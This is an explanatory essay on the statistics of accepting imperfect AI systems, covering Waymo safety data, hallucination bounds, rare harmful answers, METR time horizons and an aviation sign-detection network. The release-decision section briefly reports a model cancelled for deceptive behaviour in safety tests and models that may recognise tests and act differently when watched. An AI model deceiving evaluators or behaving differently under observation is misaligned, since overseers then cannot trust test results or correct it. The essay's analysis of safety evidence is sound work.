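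Independent researchers have also found a large reduction in crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. They had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, and they based the Waymo rate on only 64 driverless crashes. They couldn't calculate rates for other companies because those companies don't publish their mileage.

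Both comparisons cover only places where Waymo has already driven. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the cars' restriction to mapped urban roads a limitation of the data. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and the company says none of the cities it covers gets much snow.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop sign is extended while children get on or off. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car failed to stop properly for a school bus in Georgia. By early December, the Austin school district had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. A student was still in the road during one of them, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed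 stopped school buses*.

Waymo identified a software fault that contributed to its cars slowing or stopping for a school bus and then driving on. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December but had already updated all of them by 17 November. Texas officials had asked Waymo to suspend its service in school districts, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused because it believed the update was sufficient.

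The violations continued, reaching 24 in Austin by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). The NTSB investigated one that occurred on 12 January. According to its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

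In that incident, the car had stopped correctly, and a person made the immediate mistake. The result looked the same as the earlier violations, but changing the driving software to keep the car stopped longer would not necessarily prevent it. Engineers who know only how often cars pass school buses can't tell whether they need to fix one cause or several.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had solved the problem. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations involving school buses since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but the period includes the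 summer holidays, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many stopped buses the cars met. By the rule of three, no violations in 300 encounters would put an upper bound of 1% on the violation rate, and none in 3,000 would lower it to 0.1%.

### The same error in every car

A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the number of injuries, so Waymo's crash rate could stay low throughout these incidents. Even an error that does cause injuries can have little effect on the average. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and meets an unusual situation once every 100,000 miles, or 1,000 times a year. The software gets it wrong every time, and one mistake in 200 seriously injures someone. The error causes five serious crashes a year, or 0.05 per million miles. If the fleet's rate from all other causes is 0.01, its total is 0.06, still far below the 0.21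 that Waymo gives for human drivers.

Cars that run the same software share the same blind spots, while human drivers don't all have the same ones. When the Uber car hit Herzberg, the rest of Uber's Volvo test fleet was running the same system, so any of those cars could have lost track of a pedestrian in the same way. Adding cars to a fleet brings in evidence faster, but it also repeats each undiscovered error more often.

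One response is to count the evidence separately for each kind of situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide a system's operational design domain, the conditions under which it is meant to work, by factors such as rain, wind and time of day. They then estimate a separate failure rate for each combination and update it only with evidence that may have come from that combination. When they applied the method to a network that detects people and vehicles in road images, they found weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate had hidden.

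Each factor with two values doubles the number of situations, so ten such factors give 1,024 combinations, many of which will be too rare to provide much evidence. Engineers also have to think of the relevant factors. Sorting situations by weather and light would not have separated stopped school buses from other traffic, or people pushing bicycles from people riding them.

### Evidence from older software

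A company can also use a software update to correct a fault in every car at once. But the rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout the trials, and an update may change it. Suppose a company releases a new version every 10 million miles. If nobody dies while a version is in use, its own record only gives an upper limit of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human rate in 2013. To claim a lower limit, the company has to argue from more than the miles driven that the new version is at least as safe as the old ones.

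Waymo acknowledges the distinction. It uses the crash data to check its safety process after the cars are on the road, and a separate set of tests and reviews to approve each new release.

The cars and the places they drive are also changing. In July 2026, Waymo was testing its sixth-generation driving system in a new Hyundai model, while the school bus recall concerned the fifth generation. Waymo was also preparing to run cars without a human driver in Denver, where snow is common, and in August it announced that it would soon test them on freeways in Dallas. The record from Phoenix and Los Angeles is weak evidence of how the cars will perform in either setting.

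Claims Journal mentions reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars. If each of them drove 100 miles a day, they would cover another 271 million miles in less than five months. An error too rare to have appeared in all of Waymo's driving up to June 2026 could appear in that time.

Updates can still make a fleet safer in the long run. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults improves safety considerably, even if some repairs fail and the fleet keeps running in the meantime. A company can also recover some of the old evidence by running a new version on recordings of past drives and examining every case where it makes a different decision. But the other drivers in a recording can't react to that decision, so engineers have to simulate their reactions, and the result is only as reliable as the simulation.

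## Language models with measurable error rates and unforeseen errors

People ask language models about almost anything, so developers can't divide the models' use into situations and test each one, as engineers try to do for a car. Models in use also process billions of queries a day, while tests before release typically contain hundreds or thousands (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Even so, theory can predict some failure rates, including a minimum rate of invented facts and the likely frequency of some rare harmful answers.

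### Facts that appear once in the training data

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

The argument concerns base models, which are the product of pretraining, the first stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to match the probabilities of the text in a huge collection. Many facts follow patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. Learning a million birthdays doesn't help a model predict another person's, so it can give a birthday reliably only if the date was in its training data.

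A method that Alan Turing devised estimates how often a new question will concern somebody who wasn't in the data. Suppose the data contain ten statements of birthdays: three about Ann, three about Ben, two about Carla, one about Dev and one about Eva. Dev and Eva each appear in only one of the ten statements, so the singleton rate is 20%. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other nine don't mention the person it was about. The next statement from the same source should therefore have roughly a 20% chance of concerning somebody new.

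A model that gives a date for an unknown person can only guess, and will be wrong 364 times out of 365. For birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training statements, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. With 100 million statements, a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the model must be wrong at least 18.0% of the time. With one million statements the minimum is 7.7%, and with ten statements the formula gives no useful minimum. The researchers also prove that some well-calibrated model would be wrong at most 20.1% of the time in the 100-million-statement example, so the singleton rate is close to the best achievable error rate for such models.

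The proof uses the language model as a classifier that separates true statements from false ones, tested on half true statements and half random falsehoods. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives that statement a probability above 1/364. For an unknown person, a model that spreads its guesses evenly gives every date a probability of 1/365, so the classifier rejects the true date. If 20% of people are unknown, it rejects 20% of the true statements, which make up half the test, so its error rate is 10%. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's rate of false statements is at least twice the classifier's error rate, apart from small corrections, which here gives the same 20% as the singleton rate.

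### Assumptions and abstaining

A model can avoid inventing facts. It could give every birthday in its training data and answer "I don't know" to all other questions, and it would make no errors. But if the training text always gives a date, "I don't know" never appears there as an answer, so the model's δ is about 20 percentage points. This cancels the singleton rate, and the bound falls to zero. Pretraining works against such a model. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ isn't zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the loss.

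The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way and is unrelated to the answers to other questions. It also assumes that the training data contain no errors and that users' questions have the same mix of subjects as the data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these conditions fail. A different mix of subjects may not increase errors, however, because users who ask mainly about famous people would ask about fewer birthdays that the model hasn't learned. A model that can search the web may also find facts missing from its training data.

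*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of this bound, which left out questions and abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of the earlier bound becomes vacuous when the training collection is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements. Another form avoids this but needs a further assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts.

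After pretraining, developers train models further to be helpful and accurate, and could teach them to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give a mark for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) marks for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine marks. A model with an 80% chance of being right would lose one mark on average by answering, while one with a 95% chance would gain half a mark. The target resembles the confidence threshold in selective classification, except that the test designer sets it and the model has to learn to meet it.

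The theory also helps identify which questions are risky. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears often in the training data, but they are much more likely to get a date wrong if it appeared in only one obituary. Users can't see how often a fact appeared, so they have to judge the risk by how obscure the fact seems.

### Forecasting rare answers from near misses

Harmful answers may be too rare to show up in a test. By the rule of three, a model that gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test queries could still give them to as many as 0.3% of queries. A model's answers vary at random, so a query that it refuses once might still produce a harmful answer in one attempt out of 10,000. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and they measure it to get more information from the same queries.

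Their forecasts concentrate on the most dangerous queries. Let *p*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. It indicates how dangerous the worst of *n* queries is likely to be. The method assumes that, for large *n*:

−ln *p*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

This is a straight line on a graph of −ln(−ln *p*) against ln *n*. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect in use. They chose this form because extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples, shows that such values tend to follow one of three distributions. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line on this graph.

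Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth most dangerous has an elicitation probability of 10^(−4) and the most dangerous has one of 10^(−3). A tenfold rise in *n* has reduced the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the pattern continues, the next exponents are −2.25 and −1.69:

| Number of queries | Probability of a harmful answer to the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
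| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |

The total risk can be high even if the risk from each query is low. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.003% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 95%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 computer-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across four models and all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was still a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so forecasts outside the tenfold range must have missed by a factor of thousands on average, although the probabilities were mostly tiny. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time,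 compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick. A model can word the same information in many ways, so they also ran a smaller test, sampling at least 100 answers to each query and searching them for a key term. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

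The method depends on just ten queries, so an unlucky test set can skew the forecast, and a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the straight line applies. Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000, because checking longer ones would take too many queries. They also assumed that queries in use come from the same population as those in the test. An attacker who studies the model's refusals and adapts would break that assumption. Developers also have to name the harmful behaviour before they can measure its probability, so they can't use the method to forecast a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

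### Repeated runs and reworded instructions

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the language models of the time made errors even on the easiest tasks. Some failures on easy tasks have since disappeared. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, when asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answered two or three in all ten trials. Models receive text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", not letter by letter. A later model, DeepSeek-R1, spells the word out before answering and reliably counts the single D.

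Newer models, however, are still not dependable on easy tasks. In one set of tests, Rabanser and colleagues gave AI agents 165 research tasks at three levels of difficulty, which required browsing the web and handling files. Consistency usually rose or fell steadily as tasks became harder, although the researchers had expected it to be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty. Where it rose, the agent's results were least repeatable on the easiest tasks. This doesn't replicate Zhou's experiment, because an agent can also be consistent by failing every time, but it means that a user can't assume an agent will repeat its success on an easy task.

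An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run of a task has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice where the models allowed it. Results still varied, which they attribute to causes such as rounding and changes in server load. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways.

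The researchers also gave each agent five rewordings of every instruction, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription". Some models did much worse with the reworded instructions, and the latest models were generally only a little better than earlier ones. Yet most models performed well when the researchers made software tools fail 20% of the time or changed the format of the data. An engineer used to ordinary software would probably have expected the opposite, because a broken connection seems a bigger problem than a synonym. The tests covered only some of the technical changes that agents encounter in practice.

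The other set of tasks simulated an airline's customer service, where agents could change bookings and issue refunds. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violations. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys.

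These failures matter less when someone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to a programmer who reviews its code but unacceptable if it acts alone.

### A time horizon of 27 hours

Accuracy is still improving quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It fits a curve to each model's results to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check.

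This doesn't mean that such a model can work dependably for 27 hours. It fails half the tasks of that length. METR's curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the task's length, so for a task of length *t* and a time horizon of *h*:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

The number *b* determines how steeply success declines. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, a model from 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures make *b* about 0.81, which is a gradual decline. The table uses this value to calculate the task lengths for higher success rates. The last column assumes that the same value applies to a model with a 27-hour horizon.

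| Required success rate | GPT-5 | Model with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 4.9 hours |
| 95% | 3.7 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 6 minutes |

Only the two highest success rates in this table go beyond what METR reported for GPT-5, and their figures are the least trustworthy ones for that model. A curve fitted mostly to moderately difficult tasks provides little evidence about rare failures on short tasks, which may have quite different causes. The comparison still shows that the tasks a model can complete dependably can be hundreds of times shorter than its headline figure. It doesn't show which of the 27-hour tasks the model will fail, or whether it would fail the same ones again.

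The horizon is also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's tests then had few very long tasks, and METR had to guess how long a person would take on many of them. The November update added longer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a 27-hour horizon, that gives a range of 12 to 62 hours. The doubling rate hardly changed, so the trend is better established than any one model's horizon.

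Models do worse when success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer can therefore expect the next model to handle longer programming tasks, but can't infer from this how well it will do work whose quality is hard to check.

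### Deciding whether to release a model

Developers can't list every way a model could fail before deciding whether to release it. One of their main concerns is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. It based this on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned in some unknown way throughout their behaviour, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm.

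In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but made no cuts.

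Limited capabilities can be a sound reason to consider a model safe even if nobody understands its aims, because the model can't carry out a harmful plan that is beyond its abilities. But this argument weakens as models become more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the related danger that models could automate AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

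Tests can also stop a release. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do more complex tasks with less human help. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of company standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a similar account in the New York Times. The cancellation shows that OpenAI's tests could detect at least one kind of bad behaviour.

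Passing such tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a clean result on a few thousand cases can't establish a very low failure rate. Anthropic's report also lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test cases and the cases in use come from different populations, even if the questions are identical. More test cases that the model can recognise would narrow the statistical margin but wouldn't make the result more representative of the model's behaviour in use.

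## Deriving a tolerable error rate for an aircraft warning system

Engineers can judge a test result only if they know what failure rate is tolerable. In aviation, regulators set limits in advance, according to how much harm a failure could do. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a tolerable error rate for a deep network from one of these limits. The network is part of a system that warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing towards an area it must not enter. It uses images from an onboard camera to detect the "No entry" signs that mark these areas.

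### From severity to missed signs

The first step is to work out the worst effect a failure could credibly have. Guidance for large airliners sorts these effects into four classes and limits how often a failure in each class may happen on average:

| Class | Worst credible effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort or a little more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
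| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, with serious injury or death for a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Pai classifies a missed sign as a minor failure, even though it could let an aircraft enter a one-way taxiway from the wrong end or roll onto a road. The reason is that pilots are already supposed to look for the signs and slow down, so the warning is extra protection for when they are distracted. The full system can also brake the aircraft automatically, but Pai leaves that function out of the analysis.

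The network is only one of several parts that can fail, so engineers divide the limit among the parts with the help of a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that can lead to a system failure. For an average flight of four hours, the limit of 1 failure in 1,000 hours is about 4 in 1,000 flights. The share for signs the network misses is a tenth of that, or 4 in 10,000 flights. Pai assumes an aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, so the limit is 2 misses per 10,000 signs. Pai states this limit per taxi operation, which is equivalent if the aircraft meets one sign on the way to the runway and one on the way back.

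Giving a network a failure probability departs from normal practice. Engineers calculate failure probabilities for hardware, which breaks at random, but not for software, which always gives the same output for the same input. They control software errors by requiring more rigorous development for more critical functions. A trained network is also deterministic, but Pai argues that it has a failure probability because its inputs vary. Its chance of failing on the next input is the total probability of all the inputs it gets wrong. For a yes-or-no answer, this is the true error of statistical learning theory, so engineers can use the theory's error bounds in a safety assessment.

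### From missed signs to missed images

The system uses several images to detect a sign. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, an aircraft covers 15.4 metres per second. It travels 46 metres in the three seconds the pilot needs to react, and another 20 while braking. If the sign comes into range at 85 metres, about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, are left for detecting it. In that time the network processes 12 images, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The system therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more.

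Suppose the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, independently of the other images. The chance that the system misses the sign is then:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), summed from *i* = 7 to 12

Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the 12 images are the missed ones. For *p* = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1^7 × 0.9^5, or 0.000047, and the other five add only 0.000003. The chance of a missed sign rises steeply with *p*:

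| Images missed | Signs missed, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| 12.4% | 2 |
| 20% | 39 |

A miss rate of 12.4% per image just meets the target. The system misses only one sign in 5,000 even if the network fails on about one image in eight, although that network failure rate would be far too high for a system that used single images.

The threshold of six detections is a design choice. By the same formula, requiring five would allow a miss rate of about 17% per image, and requiring seven would allow about 8%. A lower threshold makes it easier to confirm a real sign, but also one that isn't there. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and acknowledges that ignoring them makes the requirements too optimistic.

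### The number of test images

Pai requires a measured miss rate of at most 10%, which leaves 2.4 percentage points between the requirement and the highest tolerable rate. As a further precaution, Pai allows the measurement to be wrong by only half of that, 1.2 points, and accepts a 0.1% chance of a larger error. The two-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the credit scorecard its margin, then determines the number of test images:

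*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε² = ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²)

The answer is 26,393 independent images. If the network misses the sign in 10% of them, its true miss rate is at most 11.2%, with at least 99.9% confidence. At that rate, the system would miss about one sign in 10,000, half the permitted number.

The total depends heavily on Pai's precautions. Using the whole gap of 2.4 points as the margin would reduce it to 6,599 images. Pai chose the 0.1% chance of a misleading test to match the order of magnitude of the 1-in-1,000 safety limit, but that limit is on how often the warning may fail in service. With the one-sided inequality and the 95% confidence that the lender used, 10,402 images would be enough for a margin of 1.2 points. Pai also notes that Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic and suggests a normal approximation, which needs about 6,800 images at 99.9% confidence for a miss rate near 10%.

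### Twelve images of the same sign

The formula for missed signs assumes that the network's misses are independent, but the 12 images show the same sign and are taken in just over a second. Dirt, glare or a parked vehicle that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next.

In the extreme case, the network misses one sign in ten and misses that sign in all 12 images. Its miss rate per image is still 10%, so it meets the requirement. But the system misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the target.

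The system can also fail to meet the target when the correlation is much weaker. Suppose that one sign in 100 is so faded that the network never detects it, and that the network misses the other signs in 5% of images, independently. Its overall miss rate is about 6% per image, well within the requirement, but the system still misses at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the permitted number.

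The assumption matters even more when the target is stricter. If a missed sign were catastrophic, the same allocation would permit 2 misses in 10 billion signs. The formula would then give a tolerable miss rate of 1.6% per image. Cutting the network's miss rate to about an eighth would appear to make the system a million times as safe, only because the formula multiplies the chances of seven separate misses. If the misses always occurred together, the system would miss 1.6% of signs, which is 80 million times the target.

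Pai concedes that the images are correlated and that the independence assumption is therefore false, but argues that the formula is used to set the requirements, not to verify them. Engineers must test the finished component with realistic, correlated image sequences, and Pai's requirements include the original limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000. A network that always missed the same signs would fail that test.

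This defence is sound as long as engineers run that test. But Pai goes too far in describing random misses as the tolerable worst case and in saying that the requirements meet the safety target "by construction". Consistent misses are worse than random ones, as Pai's own discussion of the worst case recognises, and a network can satisfy the limit per image while breaking the limit per sign. The 10% figure is a useful design target, but meeting it doesn't establish that the system is safe.

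Testing the limit per sign directly may not take much more effort, because the 26,393 images must also be independent and so have to come from many different encounters. By the rule of three, 15,000 independent encounters with signs and no misses would show, with 95% confidence, that the system meets its target, even if the images within each encounter are not independent. A system that only just meets the target would almost certainly miss at least one sign in such a test, so engineers would need a better system or more encounters.

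Twelve images from each of 2,200 filmed encounters are equivalent to only 2,200 independent samples, not 26,400, if the network tends to miss either all the images of a sign or none. The margin is then 4.2 percentage points instead of 1.2, which is larger than the gap between the 10% requirement and the 12.4% limit. Filming one sign on 100 different days has a similar problem, because the paint, position and background hardly change.

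### A procedure for accepting an imperfect model

Pai's calculation can be extended into a procedure for other models:

1. **Severity:** Name one failure and work out its worst credible effect, taking account of the people and equipment that could prevent harm.
2. **Tolerable rate:** Find or agree on a limit for that effect, then give the model its share.
3. **Required error:** Convert the share into an error rate that engineers can measure.
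4. **Evidence needed:** Calculate how many cases a test would take, and consider whether a proof or a trial could provide better evidence.
5. **Assumptions checked:** List what the calculation takes for granted, and test whatever could change the answer most.
6. **Decision:** Accept the model, restrict its use, guard it with a simpler component or reject it.

Engineers restrict a model when the evidence supports only some of its intended uses. They might allow the sign warning only in daylight, or only at airports where they have tested it. If neither a restriction nor a guard is enough, the model isn't ready for the job, however accurate it is on average.

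The table applies the procedure to two other uses as well. The tolerable rate for films is only an illustration.

| | Film suggestions | No-entry warning | Flight control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | The viewer dislikes the film | The system misses a sign | The aircraft goes out of control |
| Severity | A wasted evening | Minor, while pilots also look for signs | Catastrophic |
| Tolerable rate | 1 in 2 suggestions | 2 in 10,000 signs | 1 in a billion flight hours |
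| Evidence needed | About 1,000 ratings | At least 15,000 varied encounters | About 3 billion failure-free hours, from testing alone |
| Doubtful assumption | Tastes stay the same | Pilots stay alert | Tests cover every dangerous condition |
| Decision | Accept | Restrict to giving warnings | Reject as the only controller |

For films, 1,000 independent ratings give a margin of 3.9 percentage points, which is precise enough when the limit is 50%. If tastes change, the company will soon notice and can retrain the model, so a failed assumption does little harm. Recommending a violent film to a small child is a different failure and needs its own analysis. A company could prevent most such cases by restricting children's accounts to films with a suitable age rating, without improving the model.

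Whether the sign warning belongs in the minor class depends on how pilots behave. If they trust the system enough to stop looking for signs, a missed sign is more likely to put the aircraft somewhere dangerous. The failure might then belong in a more serious class, with a limit at least 100 times stricter, even though the network has not changed. Engineers would have to observe crews using the system to find out whether pilots stop looking. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warns in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific that people may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

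No test programme can supply the three billion hours that flight control would need. A small network with measurable inputs might allow proofs like those for the collision-avoidance system, but they would cover only properties engineers could write down. A deep network could still assist with flight control if a simpler component could keep the aircraft safe whenever the network was wrong. The safety argument would then depend mainly on that component.

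Checking the assumptions is often the hardest step. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) calls it essential to check that a network's inputs in use fit the distribution that engineers identified during development.

Engineers also have no simple way to measure whether their data represent the conditions of use. *MLEAP*, a study for EASA completed in 2024 by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. It tried a range of methods on tables, images and speech, but none could isolate the effect of even a few of these factors, and all needed careful interpretation by experts. Whether the images in Pai's example represent real airports remains largely a matter of judgement, even though the figure of 26,393 looks exact.

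### As low as reasonably practicable

A system meets the aviation limits if it stays below them. British safety law goes further and requires employers and operators to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. Engineers usually call the result a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal said that the mine's owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner could leave out a precaution only if that burden was grossly disproportionate to the risk, not just slightly greater than the benefit, and the owner had to show the disproportion.

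The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, combines this test with approximate limits on a person's yearly risk of death. It generally regards a risk above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below about 1 in a million, it doesn't usually ask for further precautions. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable.

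Suppose the sign warning already meets its target, and a second camera would prevent 0.2 deaths on average over the life of the fleet. If the operator values each prevented death at £2 million, roughly the British government's figure, the benefit is worth £400,000. If the camera programme cost £500,000, only slightly more than the benefit, the operator should probably go ahead. If it cost £20 million, 50 times the benefit, the operator would have a strong case for refusing. The law doesn't fix a ratio, so cases in between require judgement.

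Deep networks make the benefit of a second camera hard to estimate. If the two cameras failed independently, the second would catch most of the signs the first missed. But if both sent images to the same network, it would probably miss a faded sign in both images, and the second camera would help little. To estimate the number of deaths the second camera would prevent, the operator has to know why the network misses signs, as well as how often.

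The test can also support adding a network that nobody fully understands. If there is good evidence that the network would reduce deaths at a modest cost, an operator who leaves it out may have to justify that decision. The network's opacity makes this evidence harder to obtain, but it isn't a reason to ignore the lives the network could save.

### EASA's guidance on generalisation

In Europe, EASA decides what evidence a manufacturer needs before it can put a network in an aircraft. In March 2024, it published a concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works with them. Objective LM-04 in that paper reads, "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." Such a bound is an upper limit on the gap between a model's error during development and its error in operation.

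The concept paper presents the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bound as one way to meet this objective, but acknowledges that, for large models such as neural networks, these bounds are often too large "without an unreasonable amount of training data". Until researchers find tighter bounds, EASA suggests calculating one from a large test set instead. Galibert and colleagues also warn that some bounds based on the size of a network's weights move in the wrong direction, as Nagarajan and Kolter found.

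A second objective, LM-14, is for the manufacturer to verify the bound using the test set. This is a useful check if the bound was calculated from the training data. If it was calculated from the test set, repeating the calculation on the same images would add nothing, and the manufacturer would need new images to check whether the bound holds.

EASA also asks for independent test data. In safety-related uses, the test set should share no data points with the training data and should ideally come from the real world. This rule alone would let a manufacturer train on one frame of a video and test on the next, because the two frames are different data points. The concept paper recommends stricter independence requirements for more critical uses, but Pai's example shows that even a use whose failure would be minor can need them.

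An average error doesn't show how the network responds to noise, rare conditions, inputs from outside its operational design domain or adversarial examples, so other objectives require the manufacturer to test this. EASA considers mathematical proofs promising here but notes that they seem limited to local checks, such as small changes around one input. It won't accept networks that continue to learn in service. It allows manufacturers to choose a simpler model with a somewhat higher error if it meets the performance requirements, because simpler models are usually easier to train and explain and may generalise better. In Pai's example, the manufacturer could use any model that stays within the limits for images and signs, even if a larger network misses fewer.

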